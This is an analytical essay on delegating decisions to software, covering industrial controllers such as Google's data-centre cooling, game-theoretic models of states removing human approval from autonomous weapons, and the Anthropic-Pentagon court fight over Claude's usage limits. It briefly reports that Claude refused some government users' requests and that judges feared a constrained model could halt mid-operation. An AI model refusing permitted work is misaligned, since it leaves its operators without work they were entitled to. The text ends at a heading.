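Most equipment in a plant does not need a response within four seconds, and companies automate it for ordinary commercial reasons, such as saving on wages. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post day and night takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, not counting cover for illness and holidays. A water company with 200 small pumping stations would need more than 800 people to staff them all around the clock. Instead, it can use automatic controllers to start and stop the pumps according to the water level, and send a technician when an alarm goes off.

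The case for software control is stronger at remote sites. Running the pumps from a central control room also saves staff, but it needs a working communications link, and a storm that fills the tanks may bring the link down. A controller on the site can keep a tank from overflowing until someone arrives. The argument for terminal guidance in drones is similar, except that the pumping station stays in one place and its engineers can list most of what might happen there.

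Renewable energy has also made grids harder to balance by hand. Dispatchers could once do it by giving instructions to a few dozen large power stations, but they cannot direct many thousands of batteries and solar farms this way, some of whose output changes whenever a cloud passes. Software has to divide the work among them, even if people set the prices and limits it uses.

Companies also use software to save fuel. Plants usually run on rules that engineers wrote from experience, which miss some savings because the best settings depend on the weather, the load and the condition of the machines. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a building's cooling plant with 12 settings to choose. If each had only ten possible values, there would be a trillion combinations. A learned controller can search far more of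 them than a person writing rules could, and Google was an early user of one.

### How Google moved from advice to control

A data centre's servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers must carry away. In 2016 Google and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, reported on software that advised operators on running this equipment. Neural networks trained on past sensor readings predicted how efficiently the building would use energy under different settings. Other networks predicted the temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the software could discard settings likely to push either outside its limits.

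*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) reports that in a live test the software cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent and overhead, meaning all the energy that does not go to the computers, by 15 per cent. The effect on the whole electricity bill was much smaller. If a site used 12 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing, a 15 per cent cut would lower overhead to 10.2 units and total consumption by 1.6 per cent. For a company with Google's electricity bill, this is still a lot of money.

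Two years later Google let the software control the cooling directly in several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the idea came from the operators, who had found that carrying out the software's advice took too much effort and supervision. The new system picked settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day. A person could judge one choice in that time but would hardly want to spend every shift doing so. Google stopped having operators make each decision because of the workload, although the speed of the decisions did not require it.

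The operators stayed on the loop, since they could leave AI control at any time and their commands overrode the software's. The software dropped any action when its confidence in the result was low, and checked the rest against limits the operators had written. A separate control system in the building checked the instructions again before carrying them out. If the software broke a limit anyway, the plant returned smoothly to its ordinary rules. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) described the algorithm as managing the cooling "all by itself", which is accurate for the individual decisions but leaves out these safeguards.

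Google also confined the software to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, and accepted smaller savings in return. The improvement was 12 per cent when direct control began and about 30 per cent nine months later. The gap between these figures and the 40 per cent of 2016 is not a reliable measure of how much the narrower range reduced savings, because the measurements differ. The 2016 figure came from a test in which engineers switched the software on and off. The later one came from a comparison with the sites' past performance, so other changes at the sites could account for part of the improvement.

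Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane ran a stricter test on the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed commercial building. For three months at each site, they alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's ordinary rules. They excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and load. The savings were 9 per cent at one site and 13 per cent at the other. Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, so the gain over an average plant might be larger. The controller saved least on hot days with a heavy load, when it had few options because the machines were already near full capacity.

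The DeepMind researchers' account of the difficulties is at least as useful as the savings. The software had to respect 59 limits on its actions and another 24 on the results, such as temperatures. The building managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they found it very hard to write down every limit in advance. Sometimes the limits they wrote contradicted each other and left no permissible action. The researchers also found that a model could predict energy use well without using the control settings, because the old rules had rarely varied them and the historical data held little evidence of their effects. Such a model is useless for control. The team had to write special tests to catch this fault, and a company without DeepMind's engineers might have missed it.

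If a cooling controller fails, the plant can usually return to its old control rules before much harm is done, so cooling is a relatively safe place to learn to use autonomous software. Operators of a chemical reactor can have less time to switch back.

### What learned software controls now

Much of the automation that keeps a grid running in 2026, including the batteries' fixed rule, involves no machine learning. Newer kinds of AI mostly predict and advise. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries, lists established and potential uses at each level of a plant. Near the machines, a model typically looks for early signs of a fault and alerts an operator. Language models are usually used in the business offices,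 possibly on data copied out of the plant.

CISA describes a fictional company that uses a model to predict the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The company hopes to reduce downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. In the error CISA considers, the company replaces a part too early. This mistake costs little, and an engineer has weeks to catch it.

Some learned software controls equipment. According to CISA, some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that help balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, ran a learned controller on distillation equipment at a chemical plant in Japan for 35 days in 2022, and the plant's owner later adopted it for regular use. In 2025 Yokogawa announced that several such controllers were running at Saudi Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. A mistake at either plant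 could be dangerous, and the public accounts of both deployments come from Yokogawa, which sells the controllers.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the Trane trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions, unless a public primary source establishes it. Luo and colleagues, though, describe their own algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. Whether or not Google's system used reinforcement learning, it was built on neural networks, and Google let it choose the settings.

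A company can also acquire AI without looking for it. CISA reports that suppliers increasingly build AI into their devices, for instance to predict how a grid's frequency will behave, and it advises buyers to insist that suppliers disclose the AI and let them switch it off. Software that only advises operators can also be given control later, as happened at Google, and operators elsewhere may well ask for the same change.

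### Who pays for the accident?

Suppose a chemical company can save $5 million a year by letting software make decisions that its operators now make, but the change adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an accident that would do $20 billion of damage. The company would pay at most $1 billion of that, because it would then be bankrupt and its shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. Its expected loss is 0.001 × $1 billion, or $1 million a year, so its expected net gain is $4 million a year. The expected loss to society is 0.001 × $20 billion, or $20 million a year, which leaves society $15 million a year worse off after counting the saving.

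In this example, the company gains from the software if the added risk is below 0.5 per cent a year, but society gains only if it is below 0.025 per cent. If the risk falls between those two figures, even a careful company that judges the odds correctly will let software make decisions that the public would want left to people.

The company is unlikely to correct this error through experience. At 0.1 per cent a year, it has about a 98 per cent chance of going twenty years without the extra accident. By then it will have saved $100 million, and its managers may believe that the software is safe. Fifty companies making the same choice should expect one such accident between them every twenty years. If all fifty use the same controller, a single flaw could cause several chemical plant accidents in the same week, which is similar to Bell's worry about batteries.

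On the grid, the same problem can arise without an accident at any one site. Bell describes the risk from "smart" tariffs, under which software switches on appliances when electricity becomes cheap. Each owner saves a little, but if a great many car chargers and heaters switch on at once, demand jumps and the grid's frequency drops. He suggests giving each device a small random delay. The delay would barely affect owners, but no owner has much reason to add one, since one car makes no difference to the grid.

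### What holds companies back

A regulator can make a company consider losses it would not have to pay for. Ofgem delayed a £96 million annual saving until it had seen better evidence, and had an outside expert to tell it what was missing. A regulator can only apply that kind of scrutiny if it knows about the change. NESO has to submit its plan for approval, but a factory that updates its boiler software may not need anyone's approval.

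Rules can also push companies towards automation. When owners of British batteries deliberately take a unit out of service, they have been able to mark it as "disarmed" and avoid a penalty if it fails to respond to a fall in frequency. ESS News' *Ofgem approves rule changes for UK frequency response markets* (2026) reports a new penalty for owners who do this without an instruction. An owner may have a sensible private reason to switch the response off, but if many did so at once, the grid would lose protection its operator was counting on.

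Insurance premiums reflect the full damage an accident could cause only if the law makes the company liable for all of it and requires enough cover. The chemical company needs cover only for the $1 billion it might owe, which should cost little more than $1 million a year. Cover for all the damage would cost at least $20 million a year, and the software would no longer pay for itself. Insurers can still help by requiring inspections and tests before they sell a policy.

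A company will take more care to protect its reputation if its customers can leave. A business that rents computers in a data centre can move to another provider after a bad failure. But a household usually has no other local grid to join, and people who live downwind of a chemical plant may never have bought anything from it.

The most serious objection to the example is that the operators whom the software replaces also cause accidents. They get tired, misread displays and open the wrong valve. The added 0.1 per cent is meant to be net of those accidents, but in a real plant the net figure could be negative, meaning that the software makes the plant safer. Suppose the software lowers the yearly risk by 0.1 per cent and costs $5 million a year more than the operators. Society would gain $20 million in avoided damage, but the company would gain only $1 million, so it would keep its operators.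 A cap on what a company pays for a disaster therefore leads it to buy too little of the automation that prevents disasters, as well as too much of the kind that saves money and adds risk.

It is hard to find out whether a given controller raises or lowers the risk. Alternating days for three months was enough to measure a saving of 9 or 13 per cent, but a thousand such trials would not reveal a change of 0.1 per cent in the yearly chance of a disaster. Software that outperforms the operators in ordinary weeks may also leave them out of practice for an emergency. When a manager weighs the saving against the added risk, the saving has usually been measured, while the risk has been estimated, often by the people who want to install the software.

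## Why might rivals delegate more than either of them wants?

A company that keeps its human operators while a competitor replaces them loses some money, but an army that still requires human approval when its enemy no longer does may lose a war, or fear that it will. Two states could therefore both let machines decide whom to attack, even though both would rather have people decide. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes two ways this can happen.

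### Two games

Two rival states each choose whether to keep human approval for attacks or delegate the decision to software, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented, and higher ones are better.

| Outcome | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep approval | 3 each | 4 each |
| Only one delegates | 4 for the delegator, 0 for the other | 3 for the delegator, 0 for the other |
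| Both delegate | 1 each | 1 each |

In the first game, a state whose rival keeps human approval gets 4 if it delegates, because its weapons fire sooner, and 3 if it keeps approval too. If the rival delegates, the state gets 1 by delegating and 0 by keeping approval. Each state does better by delegating whatever its rival does, so both delegate and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping approval. Neither is faster than the other, and both face the risk of machine mistakes, including the danger that their weapons react to each other and start a fight. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

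The states in the second game value control more, and each would rather both kept approval than gain an advantage by delegating alone. A state's best choice now depends on what it expects its rival to do. If p is the probability that the rival keeps approval, keeping it is worth 4p on average and delegating is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Keeping approval is therefore at least as good as delegating if p is at least one half. At 60 per cent it is worth 2.4 against 2.2 for delegating, and at 40 per cent it is worth 1.6 against 1.8. The rival is making the same calculation, so each state also has to guess what the other expects of it, and two governments that both want people in control can end up delegating only because they distrust each other.

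### Enforcement or assurance

In the first game, a promise not to delegate does little, since each side gains by breaking it. A penalty of more than 1 point would help, because it would make delegating the worse choice whatever the rival does. But how well a penalty deters a state depends on how likely the state is to be caught. If inspectors detect one breach in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10 points, in a game where the best outcome is worth 4.

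No world police force exists to impose it, so states would have to punish each other, for instance by delegating for good once the other side has done so. Let δ be the chance that the two face the same choice again. Keeping approval throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ), and delegating first is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping approval is worth at least as much if δ is one third or more, which is an easy condition to meet. But if the rival needs five rounds to notice the breach, the condition becomes δ⁵ ≥ 1/3, so δ must be at least about 0.80. A state that expects to win the war with its first surprise attack won't care about later rounds.

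In the second game, each state will keep human approval if it believes the other probably will too, so neither needs to be punished. Governments could build that belief by publishing their procedures or inviting observers to exercises. This is easier than enforcement, and rivals can do it without an outside authority.

It is hard to know which game two real states are playing. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, describes something like the first when he says that an army that refuses to delegate will lose. A government that believes him will see little point in reassuring its rival, even if the rival would have welcomed it. In either game, each state has to find out whether the other still has people approving attacks.

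### Why the approval step is hard to verify

A country can count its rival's missile silos in satellite images, but it can't see from them whether a drone needs a person's approval to attack. Anduril's Altius would look the same in either case. Removing the approval step might take one software update, sent overnight to thousands of drones, so an inspector who had read the code one day would not know what the drones were running the next.

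Watching the weapon in use also does not settle whether a person or the weapon chose the target. A drone that keeps attacking after losing its radio link may be searching for a target on its own, or it may be using terminal guidance to reach one that a pilot picked ten seconds earlier. Analysts could not establish who chose the targets of Russia's V2U or the Kargu-2 in Libya, even after those drones had flown in combat.

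Engineers could build a sealed chip that prevents the warhead from arming without a coded approval and records each approval. But the owner would still have the drone and could replace the chip. Leaving out the computer needed for autonomy would offer only a little more assurance, because guidance modules are already cheap. Armies would also object to showing a rival their targeting code, since the rival might learn how to fool it.

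*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the related problem of how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle it identifies is that a government's intentions change, because new people take office and the same people change their minds. Even an honest signal of what leaders want today may be a poor guide to what leaders will want next year. The difficulty is at least as great for weapons, because a government could change the software in the middle of a crisis, when nobody is inspecting it.

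They also argue, more hopefully, that a rival unsure of American intentions may need only enough reassurance to keep it from taking drastic action. Similarly, in the second game each state needs to put the chance that the other keeps approval at only one half, and imperfect evidence might be enough for that. In the first game, a little more confidence in the rival's restraint makes no difference.

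### A race that rewards cutting corners

Both games offer only two choices, but a state can also drop its safeguards a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

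Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at:

s = μ / (en)

If the result is above 1, teams choose complete safety. With μ at 2 and e at 1, two teams take no risks. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If those five hated each other half as much, the chance would be 20 per cent. A larger μ also lowers the risk, because skill then counts for more and a team gains less by neglecting safety.

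Surprisingly, knowing about capabilities makes disaster more likely. With two teams and the same values of μ and e, the formulas give no risk of disaster when neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent when each knows only its own, and 42 per cent when each knows both. A team that learns it is weak takes more risk to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. At low enmity, the risk can be higher when teams know only their own capabilities than when they know both, but it is always lowest when they know neither.

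Armstrong and his co-authors say the model can apply to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. Much of it applies to weapons. An army that drops human approval to fire sooner trades safety for speed, and it has more reason to do so if it has many rivals, hates them, or gains a lot from a small cut in safety. The model leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success, but two states at war may well feel that way.

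Other parts of the model fit weapons badly. It has one finish and one winner, whereas armies field weapons year after year and can withdraw those that fail. A disaster in the model also ruins everyone, whereas a drone that attacks the wrong target usually harms a few civilians or its own side's soldiers, which may be terrible without making either government lose the war. If the victims are civilians on enemy territory, the army that made the mistake may suffer very little.

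In the model, the teams learn each other's capabilities, but the states in the second game need to learn about each other's safeguards, so the result about information is not necessarily an argument against inspections. A state might race faster if it learns that its rival's drones are nearly as good as its own, but slow down if it learns that a person approves their attacks. Unfortunately, an inspector who reads the targeting software is likely to learn both.

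### What the rivals are building

American officials have presented their drone programmes as part of a contest with China. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to counter Chinese forces with large numbers of cheap, expendable drones. By 2025 the programme was struggling, and late that year the Pentagon folded it into a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to Defense One (2026). The group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested up to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, DefenseScoop (2026) reported.

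Not all of that money would go to autonomy. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion was for "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance, and people fly many unmanned aircraft by remote control.

Congress has not granted the money either. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the $53.6 billion was part of a separate $350 billion package that the administration wanted Congress to pass by reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the package "is not going to happen" (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*). The Senate's draft spending bill instead offers the group an additional $3 billion, which is less than 6 per cent of the request but 13 times its 2026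 budget. In June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, suggested that it might pay for cheap autonomous weapons by giving up some expensive traditional ones, according to Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*.

In July 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created an office to manage unmanned systems. During the year it supplied American forces in the Middle East with more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 unmanned vessels and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, according to department figures in ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). The figures do not show how many of these weapons can choose a target.

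The Autonomous Warfare Command is still a plan. On 30 September Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare the new headquarters under a four-star officer. The project's leaders intend to send President Trump a candidate for commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command operating by 1 October, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

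Vincent writes that a new command needs a law, but according to National Law Review, the president can create one under existing law, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. The Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the special powers over budgets and purchasing that Hegseth wants may require legislation. If that account is right, a refusal by Congress would weaken the command but not prevent it. A Senate draft of the annual defence policy bill would authorise a similar body, but support in Congress was doubtful in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

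Russia has formed a separate branch for unmanned forces, as Ukraine did before it. It is also copying Ukraine's Delta software, which volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas and which now combines drone video, satellite images and other reports for the whole army. Bondar and Mande report in their CSIS paper that Russian military theorists identified Delta as a Ukrainian advantage and that Moscow is urgently building an equivalent called Svod. China publishes no budget comparable to the American one. It displayed unmanned combat aircraft, large underwater drones and robot dogs at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but the parade did not show who would approve their attacks.

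All this is good evidence of a race for more and better drones, but much weaker evidence of a race to remove the person who approves attacks, even though the Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine anticipates systems that act first. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, takes the rise from dozens to thousands of drones a month in Ukraine as confirmation that competition overwhelms restraint. But two armies at war will build more of any weapon that works, and human pilots flew most of these drones.

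The reasoning that drives a race is easier to find. Bondar and Mande warn that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because they say Russia is already fielding fully autonomous weapons and learning from every engagement. That claim is unproven. If the American government accepted it in the second game, it would lower its estimate of p, perhaps below one half, and delegate in response to something Russia may not have done.

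### Why commanders may refuse

A commander has to send soldiers into the area where a weapon is operating, and will be reluctant to do so if nobody can predict what it will attack. In 2003, Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three airmen. An unpredictable weapon is also hard to use alongside other forces, since infantry may have to stay out of its way and friendly drones may have to land.

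Unreliable weapons also change the games. If delegated drones waste attacks on decoys and sometimes hit their own side's troops, a state that delegates alone might get only 2, and a state that keeps approval against a delegating rival might also get 2. If the other payoffs stay as they were in the first game, keeping approval earns a state 3 rather than 2 when its rival keeps it too, and 2 rather than 1 when its rival delegates. Both states then keep people in control without a treaty or any trust in each other.

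In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the leaders of Project Agincourt promise to use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. This should weed out drones that miss, but it may not catch those that hit the wrong people unless the exercises include civilians and surrendering soldiers and the testers count attacks on them as failures.

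Restraint of this kind also lasts only while the software is poor, and an army that is losing may delegate even then. Each improvement in target recognition makes delegating more rewarding and moves the states back towards the first game.

### Limits that held and limits that failed

States have agreed to give up weapons before. In 1995 they added a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. The protocol has no inspection system, yet it has largely held. Armies gave up little because they had barely begun to use such lasers, had many other ways to disable a soldier, and could keep the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs.

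The record on chemical weapons is more mixed. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war, and the main armies in Europe did not use gas on the battlefield in the Second World War despite holding large stocks. Each side expected the other to retaliate, and gas masks would have made gas less effective. Italy used gas in Ethiopia, Japan used it in China and Iraq used it against Iran, all against opponents less able to reply in kind. A 1993 convention also banned possession and gave inspectors access to chemical plants. Syria joined in 2013 but continued to use chemical weapons. Investigators could at least prove this from traces of sarin in soil and blood, but victims' injuries would not show whether a weapon's human approval step had been removed.

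A rule about submarines is probably a closer precedent. In the 1930s the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before bringing the ship's passengers and crew to safety. Following the rule usually meant surfacing, which took time and exposed the submarine to attack, much as a drone can lose its target while waiting for approval. Germany abandoned the rule early in the Second World War. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

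Limits can also fail in peacetime if a dangerous neighbour has not accepted them. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but all five decided in 2025 to leave, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined.

These cases suggest that a limit holds best if breaking it gains an army little, if the victim can retaliate, or if outsiders can prove the breach. An army could gain a lot by breaking a rule that a person must approve every attack, and outsiders would struggle to prove it had done so. Dasdan argues that AI in general lacks the conditions that helped arms control succeed, because entering the field is cheap, compliance is hard to verify, and both civilians and soldiers find the technology useful. That seems right for AI as a whole, but states could limit one use of autonomy without giving up the software, just as the laser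 protocol did not require them to give up lasers.

A ban on weapons that search for people and attack them without human approval would still allow missile defence and drones that finish an attack on a target a pilot has chosen. Most armies would lose less under it than under a general rule, because soldiers on foot move slowly, which leaves more time for a human to approve an attack. Inspectors would still struggle to verify the ban, so it could last only if, as with the laser protocol, states did not badly want what they gave up. It would be hardest to keep between the trenches in eastern Ukraine, where an army short of troops could gain a great deal by breaking it.

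## What happens when an AI company refuses to supply autonomous weapons?

Rival states may struggle to agree on a limit, but the private companies that sell them much of their military software can try to set their own. Anthropic, the American maker of the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in autonomous weapons, and in March 2026 the Pentagon barred the company from military work. Two courts have since ruled on the dispute, one for Anthropic and one for the Pentagon.

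### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), mostly from facts that neither side disputed. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon knew these terms in July 2025, when it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

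That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to other suppliers, ordering that every contract for AI services permit "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

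According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), relations also suffered after an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

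On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since together they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and essential.

Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the risk assessment, was still negotiating and wrote to Amodei that he thought they were "very close".

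### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws with different definitions of a supply-chain risk, so the company sued in two courts.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
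| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, 2–1 |

Lin held that the first law concerns covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. In court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy AI elsewhere, a right Anthropic had never disputed.

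The D.C. Circuit read the second law more broadly in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), where Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude. They took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That definition requires no bad motive, so under it Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if, as Katsas accepted, it does so with "noble intentions".

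According to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*, his main worry was that an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Claude had more than once refused government users' requests. The majority held that the president and the secretary must weigh such risks. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions.

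This fear has some basis. Anthropic trains every new version of Claude, and a refusal that the Pentagon's tests had missed could first appear during an operation. But there is little evidence that Anthropic would cause one on purpose. The ban on autonomous weapons was only a term in the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing it. Lin found that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and cannot change or switch off a model once it is installed. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim to the contrary in the Washington case. The majority relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and on updates the company could in theory send.

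Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The judges disagreed about whether the law's definition covers what Anthropic did. The argument against the majority is that a restriction the supplier announces and writes into the contract is not the risk Congress described. At the hearing in May, Henderson had said she saw no evidence for the designation and called it "a spectacular overreach", according to WPXI's *Appeals court judges appear to be divided over Pentagon's legal dispute*.

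The main weakness of the majority's definition is its breadth. All the large AI suppliers train their models to refuse some requests, so by this definition they all manipulate their products. Anthropic made a similar objection on 13 October, when it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to grant a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). When he wrote on 20 November, the court had not decided and the Pentagon's ban remained in force. That day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, so a settlement did not look close.

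### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but nobody elected Amodei. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at a think tank that supported the government in court, makes this argument in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that it may not become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

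Michael says that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms, and the call was part of an offer to relax those terms. The offer was still a poor one for emergencies, because a ship's crew with twenty seconds to stop a missile could not make the call.

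Amodei agrees that the military, not a company, makes military decisions. He describes his two exceptions as "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Anthropic's refusal would not stop the Pentagon from building an autonomous weapon with someone else's model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers. This answers the charge that Anthropic has a veto fairly well before a model is in use, but it is less convincing once soldiers depend on the model. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed, which suggests that it could not replace the model quickly.

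The promise to use AI only lawfully also gives less protection than it seems to. The main American rule written specifically for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is a Pentagon policy that the secretary of defense can rewrite. International humanitarian law also applies, and the secretary cannot change it alone, but states disagree about what it requires of these weapons. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" is therefore partly agreeing to whatever the Pentagon later decides to allow.

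The Pentagon claimed not to want what Anthropic was refusing to supply, autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to a February statement by its spokesman reported by Fox News. If he meant that a person would approve each target, Anthropic's restriction would have barely limited the Pentagon, and the quarrel was about who had the right to impose it. But human involvement could also mean only that an officer launches the weapon, which then picks its own targets.

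Michael has since described Anthropic's restrictions as much wider, saying in November that the company forbids the use of its software for battlefield management and weapons development. But RedState, which is friendly to the administration, reports that Anthropic did permit weapons development, and according to Lin, only the two restrictions were left in dispute.

### An objection that could expire

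Anthropic says it refuses to supply Claude for autonomous weapons because Claude is not reliable enough, an objection that a better model could resolve. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that his proposals came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing its expertise in military operations.

It would take a lot of testing to show that a model was reliable enough. To be 95 per cent confident that a model picks the wrong target in fewer than one attack in 1,000, the Pentagon would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a mistake, including some in which an opponent tries to deceive the software. A model that erred in exactly one attack in 1,000 would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through that many trials without an error (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The testers would have to start again with each new version, because Anthropic replaces a model by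 training another one. Somebody would also have to choose the acceptable error rate, and in Lin's account of the emails, Amodei does not propose one.

Someone who believes that no machine should ever decide to kill would not change their mind after 3,000 perfect trials. Anthropic has not based its refusal on that belief, but its position is not purely technical either, since it told the court that dropping its restrictions would "contradict our deeply held values". Its objection to surveillance is plainly different. Anthropic argues that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written for, and a more capable model would make that problem worse.

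A sound argument about reliability does not by itself justify a ban. If a truck's axle may break under more than ten tonnes, the manufacturer prints the limit in the manual, and an army can decide to exceed it in an emergency. Anthropic could have given the Pentagon a similar warning and left the choice to the commander. The best reason to go beyond a warning is that a faulty weapon may kill civilians who never accepted the risk. The Pentagon can reply that a faulty artillery shell may also kill such civilians, and shell manufacturers do not choose the targets.

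The judges who ruled against Anthropic nearly agreed with it about the technology. At the May hearing, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They meant this as a reason to let the Pentagon distrust Anthropic, but it is also a reason not to let any company's language model choose targets.

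### Google's pledge and OpenAI's contract

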